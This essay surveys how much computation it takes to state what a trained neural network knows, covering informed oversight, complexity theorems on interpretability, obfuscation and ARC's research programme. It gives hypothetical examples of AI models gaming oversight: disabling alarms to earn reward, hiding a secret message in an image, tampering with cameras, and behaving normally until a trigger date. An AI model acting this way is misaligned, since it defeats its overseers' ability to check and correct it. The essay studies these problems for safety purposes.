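# The computational cost of stating what a trained model knows

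## Running a model, training it and stating what it knows

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. An automatic procedure called training finds those numbers. Large networks now write software and prove theorems, and much of the knowledge they use has never been written down. Their makers can run a network and measure how well it does, but they generally cannot tell what it has learned by looking at its weights. Computer scientists do not yet know whether stating that knowledge must take more computation than running the network, or more than training it. The question also has practical importance for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

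### A program that nobody wrote

Most training uses gradient descent. The procedure starts from random weights, runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a single number for how wrong the outputs are. It then uses calculus to find whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that error, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this with another batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. The result is a program, a fixed sequence of arithmetic that turns an input into an output, but it has no comments or variable names because nobody designed it.

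The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano treats training as a search through programs. In one example from his *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the search finds a simple program that labels a set of training images well, and someone then applies that program to a new image. The reason to trust the new label is that the program did well on the training images. In Christiano's example, a program that recognises dogs might respond to a particular curve that often appears in pictures labelled "dog". A learned subroutine is a part of a network that training found and that does one such job. Gradient descent doesn't require a learned subroutine to occupy one region of the network or to correspond to an idea that people have a word for.

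### Knowledge and its readers

To call any of this knowledge, we need a test for when a program knows something. Christiano suggests several, one of which uses the prime number 113327. If a program returns 1 when given this number, and would have returned 0 if the number had been composite, then it is reasonable to say that the program knows 113327 is prime, because its output depends on that fact. Christiano admits that this test may be impossible to define precisely, since it depends on what the program would have done if arithmetic had been different. Whoever ascribes the knowledge must also not do the hard work themselves, which matters a good deal when measuring how much computation it takes to state what a program knows. Otherwise, they could credit a program with knowledge that they had worked out themselves.

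Knowledge is explicit for a given reader, human or program, when that reader can use it directly and with little work. It is implicit when the system's behaviour depends on it but the reader would have to work to extract it. For example, a reader can find a person's number in a printed telephone directory of 100,000 entries in about 17 steps, by opening the book in the middle, discarding the wrong half and repeating. To find out whose number 555 0142 is, the same reader may have to go through every entry. The directory contains both kinds of information, but only the first is explicit for this reader. Both are explicit for a computer that also has a copy sorted by number.

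While a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. The next layer may need only a single multiplication to use a fact contained in those numbers, but an engineer who prints them out may not be able to see it. Christiano's extreme example is a program that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a great deal of information about them, but only as atomic positions. Someone who wants to know what Alice is doing needs a way to translate those positions into facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding such a translation is not much harder than finding the simulation was, though he offers no proof.

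Extraction is the work of building such bridges: it turns what a model uses implicitly into explicit knowledge for some reader.

### What there is to pay for

| Cost | What it covers | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | The computation for one pass of the model on one input | At every run |
| Training cost | The computation that goes into finding the weights | Once per model |
| Extraction cost | The computation and human labour that go into extraction | Once per model, once per question, or some of each |
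| Reading and checking cost | The effort of taking in an extracted statement and confirming that it is true of the model | For each statement and each reader |

Training a language model takes far more computation than running it. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate about two operations per weight to process one token (a word or a piece of one), and about six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with 10 billion weights then needs about 2 × 10^10 operations for a one-token run. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, as many as three trillion such runs. The claim that extraction takes more computation than running the model is therefore much weaker than the claim that it takes more than training. An extraction that took a million times the computation of a one-token run would still use less than a millionth of the computation used in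 training.

The average computation needed to extract an answer also depends on how many questions are asked. If a method needs F operations of preparation and then v operations for each question, q questions take F + qv operations. A method with F = 10^20 and v = 10^10 takes fewer operations in total than one that needs no preparation and uses 10^12 operations per question, but only after about a hundred million questions. That is a modest number for a company that wants to check every answer of a popular chatbot, but a court that wants to know why a model refused one loan would do better with the method that needs no preparation.

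The computation needed also depends on how much the asker wants to know. The answer to a targeted question, such as whether a network uses the grass in the background to decide that a picture shows a dog, can leave out nearly everything else about the network. A full account covers everything the model has learned, including subroutines nobody thought to ask about. Targeted questions presumably take less computation to answer, but someone has to think of them first, which is a problem when the worry is about something unexpected. Even if a machine could produce a full account with no computation, someone would still have to read it. Christiano points out that a comprehensible argument for why a strategy works may be much larger than the strategy itself and much harder to find.

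### What a model uses and what is true of it

What a model knows can be very different from what we would like to know about it, though people often treat the two as the same. A small circuit illustrates the difference.

A circuit might have 30 yes-or-no inputs and 200 gates, where each gate applies AND, OR or NOT to one or two earlier values and the last gate gives the output, 0 or 1. One run takes 200 operations and produces 200 values. Running the circuit and recording these values takes hardly more work than running it alone, and the record contains everything the circuit computed on that input.

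Now ask whether the circuit ever outputs 1. The answer is a plain fact about the circuit, and it need not be among the 200 values on any run. The circuit has no use for it. Someone who tries the inputs one after another may have to go through all 2^30 of them, a little over a billion runs, or about 2 × 10^11 operations. At a billion operations a second, a single run takes a fifth of a microsecond and the full search about three and a half minutes. That is bearable, but each further input doubles the search. With 60 inputs and still only 200 gates, the run costs what it did before and the search takes more than 7,000 years. (If the circuit outputs 1 on a fair share of its inputs, a handful of random trials will find one. The long search is for the cases where the 1 is rare or absent.)

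Under Christiano's condition, the circuit does not know whether it ever outputs 1, because any procedure that finds the answer does the hard work itself. The same is true of much that people want to know about a trained network, such as whether any input would lead it to give dangerous advice. The network may not represent that fact anywhere. The difficulty of establishing such facts is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the knowledge a network does use is hard to extract.

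Theorems about the difficulty of such questions use terms from complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The circuit question belongs to NP because an input on which the circuit outputs 1 is such a proof, and checking it takes one run. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The circuit question is also NP-hard. These definitions concern the worst case, so an algorithm counts as fast only if it is fast on every input. Average-case complexity measures how long an algorithm takes on inputs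 drawn from a stated probability distribution, and a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. A trained network is neither the worst circuit of its size nor a random one, so applying either kind of result to it requires an extra argument.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most researchers believe it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons for believing it. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for satisfiability (the circuit question, asked of a logical formula) and similar problems, without success. The second, which the author finds better, is that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would put every problem in NP into P. The wave of AI-generated mathematics in the autumn of 2026 has not changed the status of the question. Fortnow (2026)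 observed in *Open No More* that none of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released that October brings a settlement of P versus NP any closer.

The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger belief, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it doesn't help with the 30-input circuit. No computer could store an input of that size. In practice people use other programs, called SAT solvers, which rule out whole blocks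 of inputs at a time and often finish quickly, but aren't guaranteed to.

If the circuit outputs 1 for some input, whoever finds that input can convince anyone else by running the circuit on it once. But no known kind of proof that a circuit never outputs 1 is short for every such circuit.

### Informed oversight

Extraction cost entered AI safety through a problem that Christiano calls informed oversight. Suppose a company trains a model to defend its computers and rewards it whenever there is no sign of a break-in. The model can earn the reward either by stopping intruders or by disabling the alarms. An overseer who sees every bit that crosses the network has the same data as the model but may still be unable to tell which it is doing, because gradient descent has given the model an understanding of those bits that the overseer lacks. To reward the right behavior, the overseer must know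 whatever the model knows about how good the action is.

The problem can remain even when the overseer is more intelligent than the system it oversees. *Informed oversight*, an AI alignment article on Arbital, describes a strong agent B that scores the output of a weaker agent A. The scores give A the right incentive only if, as far as A can tell, they are a good estimate of the output's true value. They can fall short of this even though B is more capable, because A may have had thoughts while producing the output that B has not had.

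In one of Arbital's examples, A must produce a string that results from applying a one-way function to some input beginning with 111. A one-way function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. A picks such an input and applies the function once. B sees only the result and would have to search for an input that fits, which could take 2^60 attempts, roughly 10^18, if the unknown part is 60 bits long. The input is knowledge that A used, and if B could extract it from A's computation, B could check the string by applying the function once.

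In another example, A must produce a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it. A commenter on the article notes that this case differs because there is no short proof that the picture is good, only a proof that it is bad. The same is true of the circuit that never outputs 1. A model that has hidden a message has no incentive to reveal the proof, so the overseer would have to get it from the model's internal computation. According to Arbital, that requires some understanding of how the model's thinking is organised. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later pursued this difficulty with a model that predicts what cameras will show and may know that someone has tampered with them.

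In informed oversight, the overseer needs to know the facts on which the model acts, but not every mechanism that produced them. Whether developers will do even this depends on how much compute it takes. If judging an action takes ten times as much compute as running the model, a developer who wants to use no more compute on oversight than on running the model can judge one action in ten. Christiano considers a slowdown of that order tolerable. If judging takes a million times as much, the developer could judge one action in a million, and would have to take the rest on trust or train the model only on actions that people understand without help.

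In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could have done for them. A developer who always refuses is at a disadvantage against one who approves, and the disadvantage grows with the amount of computation needed to find out what the AI knew.

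## The view that stating what a model knows can be far harder than running it

The computation needed to state what a model knows may have no useful upper limit. Complexity theorists can describe programs that run quickly but, under widely held assumptions, can't be reverse-engineered quickly. They have also proved that, unless P equals NP, there is no fast general method for answering ordinary questions about why a network gave a particular output. These results are the best reason to expect that extracting what a model knows will take far more computation than running it.

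### One-way functions

A laptop can multiply two 500-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method lets ordinary computers recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Shor's algorithm would do it on a large quantum computer, but nobody has built one large enough. Multiplication of primes is therefore a candidate one-way function.

A function f is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes it but every polynomial-time algorithm, including randomized ones, has only a negligible chance of inverting it. Inverting f means finding, given only f(x) for a random n-bit string x, any input that f maps to f(x). A chance is negligible if, for every fixed c, it falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

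Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence requires more than P ≠ NP, which guarantees only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. A one-way function requires inputs that are hard on average and a quick way to produce them along with their solutions. In *Every call*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes P ≠ NP as necessary but not sufficient for cryptography based on hard problems.

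Suppose that an early layer of a network produces two large primes and a later layer receives only their product. The product determines both primes, but a reader who has only the later activation can't feasibly compute them. A reader with access to the earlier layer can read them directly. The rest of the network can't use the primes either, because it also has only the product. A one-way function therefore doesn't by itself separate what a model can use from what an outsider can read. That separation requires a program that can keep using a secret even though no one with the code can extract it.

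### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it works as before but no efficient algorithm can uncover its inner structure. Software companies have long shuffled the logic of their programs to stop users from modifying them. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) recounts that people regularly undo the shuffling. Cryptographers wanted a method with a proof of security.

Ideally, the rewritten code would reveal nothing that a person couldn't learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method achieves this for every program. Their counterexamples are programs that output a secret when the input is a program that behaves as they do. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can learn the secret by running it on itself, which someone who can only submit inputs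 can't do because they have no such code to submit.

Researchers then turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two circuits C₀ and C₁ of equal size that give the same output on every input. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised procedure O that preserves what a circuit computes and for which every polynomial-time test T satisfies

|Pr[T(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(O(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ).

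Here λ sets the level of security, and ε is negligible in λ. A person given one of the two obfuscated circuits can hardly do better than guess which original it came from. For example, one circuit might test whether a number is divisible by 6 by checking divisibility by 2 and then by 3, while another does long division by 6. After obfuscation, no efficient reader can tell which method the original used, though anyone can still discover that the circuit accepts multiples of 6 by running it on different numbers.

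The definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every circuit of the given size that computes the function reveals some fact, the obfuscated one reveals it too. An obfuscator could satisfy the definition even if P equalled NP, by replacing each circuit with the smallest equivalent one and choosing the first in alphabetical order if several tied. The obfuscated versions of C₀ and C₁ would then be identical, and therefore indistinguishable, but the reader would get a circuit with every superfluous step removed. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides secrets only if one-way functions also exist.

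After two decades of failed attempts, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build such an obfuscator from four assumptions, each of which cryptographers had studied for other reasons:

- Learning with errors is hard. This is the problem of solving a large system of linear equations in which every right-hand side is slightly off.
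- A related problem, in which a small share of the right-hand sides are completely wrong, is also hard.
- Some generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.
- A problem about certain elliptic-curve groups is hard.

The same researchers later dropped the assumption that learning with errors is hard. The construction requires its underlying problems to resist even attackers who spend 2^(n^δ) steps, for some fixed δ above zero. That is more than polynomial time but can be far less than 2^n.

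If the assumptions hold, no general extraction method can be both efficient and complete. A method that could recover the steps used to build any program in polynomial time would tell the two divisibility circuits apart, which the assumptions rule out. Running the obfuscated program takes only polynomially more computation than running the original. Under similar assumptions, networks can also, in theory, have behaviour that no efficient test detects.

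The polynomial overhead of obfuscation is still far too large in practice. According to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), running the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A faster scheme, diamond obfuscation, relies on much less tested assumptions and is also infeasible, so nobody has obfuscated a large network with these schemes. The theorem proves that no method works on every program, but it remains unknown whether ordinary training ever produces a program on which all methods fail.

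### Questions about a single answer

Other theorems address questions that people ask about a model's decisions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a trained system to reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or which features were enough for rejection regardless of the rest of the paper, such as having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. One could also ask how many papers with certain features the system accepts.

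These can be stated as exact problems for a model with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Minimum change is the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k inputs can alter the output. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values fix the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Minimum sufficient reason is the problem of deciding whether such a set exists with at most k members. Counting completions is the problem of counting how many settings of the remaining inputs give the output 1 when some inputs are fixed.

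Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart in which each step tests one input and no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network that computes such sums in layers and replaces negative values with zero between layers.

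| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. In coNP, every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check quickly, as every "yes" answer does in NP. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every possible response, this holds?", and theorists believe that some of them would stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

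The coNP entry for multilayer perceptrons follows from a short argument, which turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃).

A network can compute each logical step by adding and subtracting values and replacing negative results with zero. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1), and "a or b" is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). A final threshold at one half gives the output. The network's size is proportional to the formula's, so building it takes little time.

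Setting all three variables to 0 makes the first bracket false, so the formula is false and the network outputs 0. The empty set of inputs is a sufficient reason for that 0 exactly when the network outputs 0 on all eight possible inputs, meaning that no assignment satisfies the formula. It is not a sufficient reason here, because x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 satisfies the formula. Fixing a single input is enough, though. When x₂ is 0, the first two brackets can't both be true, because one requires x₁ and the other requires not x₁. So x₂ alone is a smallest sufficient reason. So is x₃ alone, because when x₃ is 0, the last bracket is true only if x₂ is also 0. If the last bracket were "not x₂", no assignment would satisfy the formula and the empty set would be enough.

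The same steps apply to any formula. If the first input tried makes the formula true, it is already known to be satisfiable. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore decide satisfiability quickly, and P would equal NP. Finding the smallest reason requires choosing among sets as well as checking each one, which puts that problem in the harder class Σ₂ᵖ.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, finds the same difficulty in the practical task of deciding whether a fixed system would make all the same decisions without a given input. If a compact circuit describes the system, this check is coNP-complete even when there are only two possible actions. If some combinations of inputs can never occur, several different sets of inputs may be enough to preserve the decisions, and finding one within a given budget is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Tests can also understate how many inputs are needed.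 For a handwritten-digit classifier that receives each image as 16 blocks with four possible values each, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce its answers on 510 test images, but 15 are needed to reproduce them on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Simas could establish this without checking every combination because the classifier is a decision tree whose leaves divide the inputs into boxes, a shortcut that an arbitrary circuit for the same function would not provide.

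Additive structure can also make a model easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that process each input separately and add up the results. For ordinary networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason can take exponentially many NP-hard checks. For additive ones, after some preparation on each small component, the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that when each input has a fixed short list of possible values, smallest sufficient reasons can be found in polynomial time, but deciding whether an input is redundant everywhere is coNP-complete.

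The perceptron column in the table shows why these classes should not be read too broadly. A perceptron is a list of weights and a threshold, which is about as explicit as a model can be, yet counting its completions is #P-complete. The hardness also applies to the exact count. Running any network on 10,000 random completions estimates the share that gives 1 to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. That is good enough for the journal's author, but useless to someone worried about one bad input in a trillion.

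### Finding the responsible part

Researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to find the set of components that produces a behaviour, which they call a circuit. A circuit is faithful if the rest of the network can be switched off without changing the output much. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons. They found that identifying the smallest faithful circuit is intractable even for a single input. Many versions stay intractable when properties of the network or circuit, such as depth or size, are small, and approximate answers are often just as hard to get.

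*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show where the difficulty comes from. The network combines its components' outputs with exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Three of the components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the three output x₂. Removing any one of them spoils the result, so the circuit looks as small as possible. But removing both copies of x₁ at once leaves a single component that still outputs x₂. Making sure a circuit is the smallest therefore requires considering the removal of groups of components, and the number of groups doubles with each extra component.

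A more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Adolfi and colleagues define this as a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. The search starts by listing the network's components in any order, to be switched off one after another. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so at least one removal along the way must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. Testing the halfway point, then repeatedly halving the remaining range, finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million components. If the question concerns a single input, each test takes one run of the network. The result identifies one indispensable component, but most of the others in the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues also translate some of the hard searches into standard problems for which good practical programs exist.

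### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The classifications by Barceló and colleagues in the table, and those by Simas, do not depend on any hypothesis about exponential time. If P ≠ NP, they imply that no polynomial-time method exists. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 therefore does not affect them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

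More precise claims about cost did lose support. Before October a theorist could have added that checking a sufficient reason takes time 2^(cs) on some networks of size s, because a 3-SAT formula turns into a network of similar size. That argument no longer works, but this doesn't mean anyone can now check networks quickly. Using the new algorithm on a network generally requires a formula with a variable for every internal value as well as every input. The 30-input circuit with 200 gates would become a formula with about 230 variables, while exhaustive search has only 30 inputs to vary. Similarly, Computational Complexity explains that the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

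The results of Adolfi and colleagues on small circuits and small networks are in a different position, as is a further theorem by Barceló and colleagues, which suggests that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. They belong to parameterised complexity, which asks whether an algorithm can limit explosive growth in running time to one small quantity k, such as the size of the circuit sought. Such results typically assume that no algorithm can do this for the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph. The exponential time hypothesis implied that assumption and was a main reason for believing it. The assumption may well still be true, because, as Computational Complexity points out, the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

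The new algorithm has not broken the assumptions behind obfuscation, although one of them concerns a problem it can solve. When each output bit of a generator depends on only a few bits of the seed, recovering the seed is a satisfiability problem of the kind that the algorithm solves. The algorithm therefore refutes any claim that such an attack must take 2^(cn) steps for an n-bit seed. But obfuscation requires only that the attack take at least 2^(n^δ) steps. With δ = ½ and a seed of 10,000 bits, that is 2^100 steps, far fewer than the new algorithm would take. To threaten every such assumption, an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), and Computational Complexity notes that OpenAI's result is far from this.

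*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has a quantum algorithm for structured versions of learning with errors, in which the equations follow a pattern that allows smaller keys. The result, from the end of November, affects an assumption related to those discussed here, but the general version of the problem apparently remains hard. The obfuscator of Jain and colleagues was already vulnerable to quantum computers, because Shor's algorithm breaks its elliptic-curve groups. An obfuscator meant to withstand quantum attack would now have to avoid the structured versions and accept larger keys.

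The case for P ≠ NP looks a little stronger than it did. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the corresponding statement for circuits that only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it concerns the permanent, a sum over all the ways of pairing the rows of a matrix with its columns. Polynomial-size circuits of this kind can't compute the permanent. This is a step towards proving P ≠ NP, but ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, and it's still open whether they could count completions quickly.

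### Knowledge in use and facts about behaviour

Most of these theorems concern facts about a model rather than knowledge the model uses. The same is true of the question of whether the 30-input circuit ever outputs 1. A network that rejects a paper doesn't compute how many similar papers it would accept, find the smallest set of features sufficient to determine its decision, or check whether one of its inputs is redundant.

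Circuit discovery is closer to what the network does. A single run on a given input gives the value of every component, and an engineer can switch off any set of components and run the network again. The hard part is finding the smallest faithful set, but only the reader needs the set to be small; the network's computation doesn't depend on it. A defender of the view can fairly reply that people can't read a circuit with a million components, so extraction for human readers still requires searching for a small one. That is a good argument if the reader insists on the smallest circuit, but a much weaker one if a reasonably small circuit will do.

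Only the argument from obfuscation directly concerns knowledge that a program uses when it runs. An obfuscated program can rely on a secret every time it runs, even though nobody who has the code can state that secret. The argument that we may be unable to state what a model knows therefore depends on the cryptographic assumptions behind obfuscation and on whether trained networks resemble obfuscated programs.

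### Circuits with proofs

People can still solve particular cases of an NP-hard problem, and Hadad and colleagues show how much computation this takes in circuit discovery. They start with the whole network and try removing components one at a time. Before accepting a removal, they join the reduced network to the original so that both receive the same input, and use a verification program to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers every input in a small region around the given images. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but checked only sampled inputs.

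The experiments used small image networks of the kind used in an annual contest for verification programs. The components were single neurons for the digit images and filters, which each detect one pattern across the whole image, for the other images. The table gives averages over 100 batches of images.

| Images | Time with sampling | Time with proof | Sampled circuits that were faithful across the region | Size of proved circuit |
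|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 19 filters |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 30 filters |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 16 neurons |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 7 filters |

All the proved circuits were faithful across the region and only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Hadad and colleagues also proved a different guarantee, under which the circuit must keep working whatever values the remaining components could take on nearby inputs. Proving this took between 176 and 5,409 seconds on average. In some runs they also proved that a circuit was the smallest possible. To do this, they found small groups of components such that every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group, then computed the fewest components that could cover all the groups.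 This covering problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often solve it.

On the object images, a proof took nearly 13,000 times as long as the sampling method, which itself runs the network repeatedly. Extracting a proved circuit therefore took at least four orders of magnitude longer than running the network, and these networks were far smaller than a chatbot. Larger networks have more components to test, and each test is harder to verify. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect the limit to keep rising. A proved circuit identifies which filters are enough to produce an answer, but it doesn't state what any of them detects.

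## The view that explaining a model costs about as much as training it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Christiano leads, believes that a full account of a trained network should take about as much computation as training the network did. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read this account, so a computer program would use it. The account would be built during training, because some structure might be impossible to find in the finished weights.

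### Outrageous coincidences

The view starts from the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have an explanation. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians believe it. Gowers's reason is that any imbalance would be an outrageous coincidence. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits, someone should be able to explain why, even if they couldn't prove it.

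ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The chance that none does is about 10^(−445), or about e^(−2^n) for general n.

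Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, which is a complete explanation of why P holds. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a short explanation that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
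- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V is less strict than a proof checker. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so about 37 per cent of such circuits have property P by chance. The only thing to explain about these circuits is that they leave the first n bits unchanged. V has to accept that explanation, so it will also accept some circuits that lack P.

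This leniency matters because deciding whether P holds is coNP-hard. For any circuit D with n inputs and a one-bit output, we can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, and every circuit that never outputs 1 would have a short proof that it never does. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP. ARC asks only that V reject nearly all random circuits, and would consider changing its research direction if even this turned out to be impossible.

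The conjecture is compatible with obfuscation because it requires only that an explanation exist. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could include the original circuit and the random bits the obfuscator used, and V could rerun the obfuscator on them to check that the output matches. Someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to find that advice.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a coincidence might not be surprising. In deep random networks that replace negative values with zero, the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with each layer. They show that the outputs of very wide random networks become nearly independent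 if the nonlinear function each neuron applies averages zero over a Gaussian (bell-curve) input, as the S-shaped function tanh does.

The conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, this isn't rare enough. There are 2^n inputs, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of making all the outputs negative, so about 37 per cent of random networks should have the property by chance. A verifier that accepts all of these can't reject 99 per cent of random networks. Changing the property so that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative would fix the problem, because a random network is extremely unlikely to have that property.

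Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, they take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure people can detect. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

### Three one-in-a-million events

ARC wants explanations mainly to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

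ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe detector, a program that examines a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not. The detector may be too slow to run on every output. Its average result over a given distribution of inputs is the probability of catastrophe, and developers who could compute that average could train the model to reduce it.

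Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model and detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18). About a million samples are enough for a rough estimate of each condition's probability, or 3 × 10^6 in total. Without knowing the structure, someone would need about 10^18 samples to see all three conditions hold at once. (A million samples would contain only about one case of each condition. Estimating each probability to within 10 per cent would take about 100 million, which is still tiny compared with 10^18.)

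The calculation is correct only if the conditions are independent. If the third always held whenever the first two did, the probability of catastrophe would be 10^(−12), a million times higher, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The explanation therefore has to use the way the model works to show that the conditions are independent.

### Matching sampling

ARC calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. Let M be a type of network with weights θ, and split its input into a context c and a remainder x, both made of random bits. In a chess program, for example, c might set the starting position and x the random choices made during the game. The aim is to estimate, for a given c, the average of M_θ(c, x) over all x.

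According to ARC, every type of network has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- |π| ≤ O(|θ|), so the explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights;
- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]];
- G is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The second and third conditions require G to do at least as well as sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes 1/ε² times as long as one run, and the expected squared error is ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs to reach a typical error of a hundredth of a standard deviation. If there were only one average to estimate, π could simply contain the answer. The context c prevents this because π has no room to list the answers for an enormous number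 of contexts.

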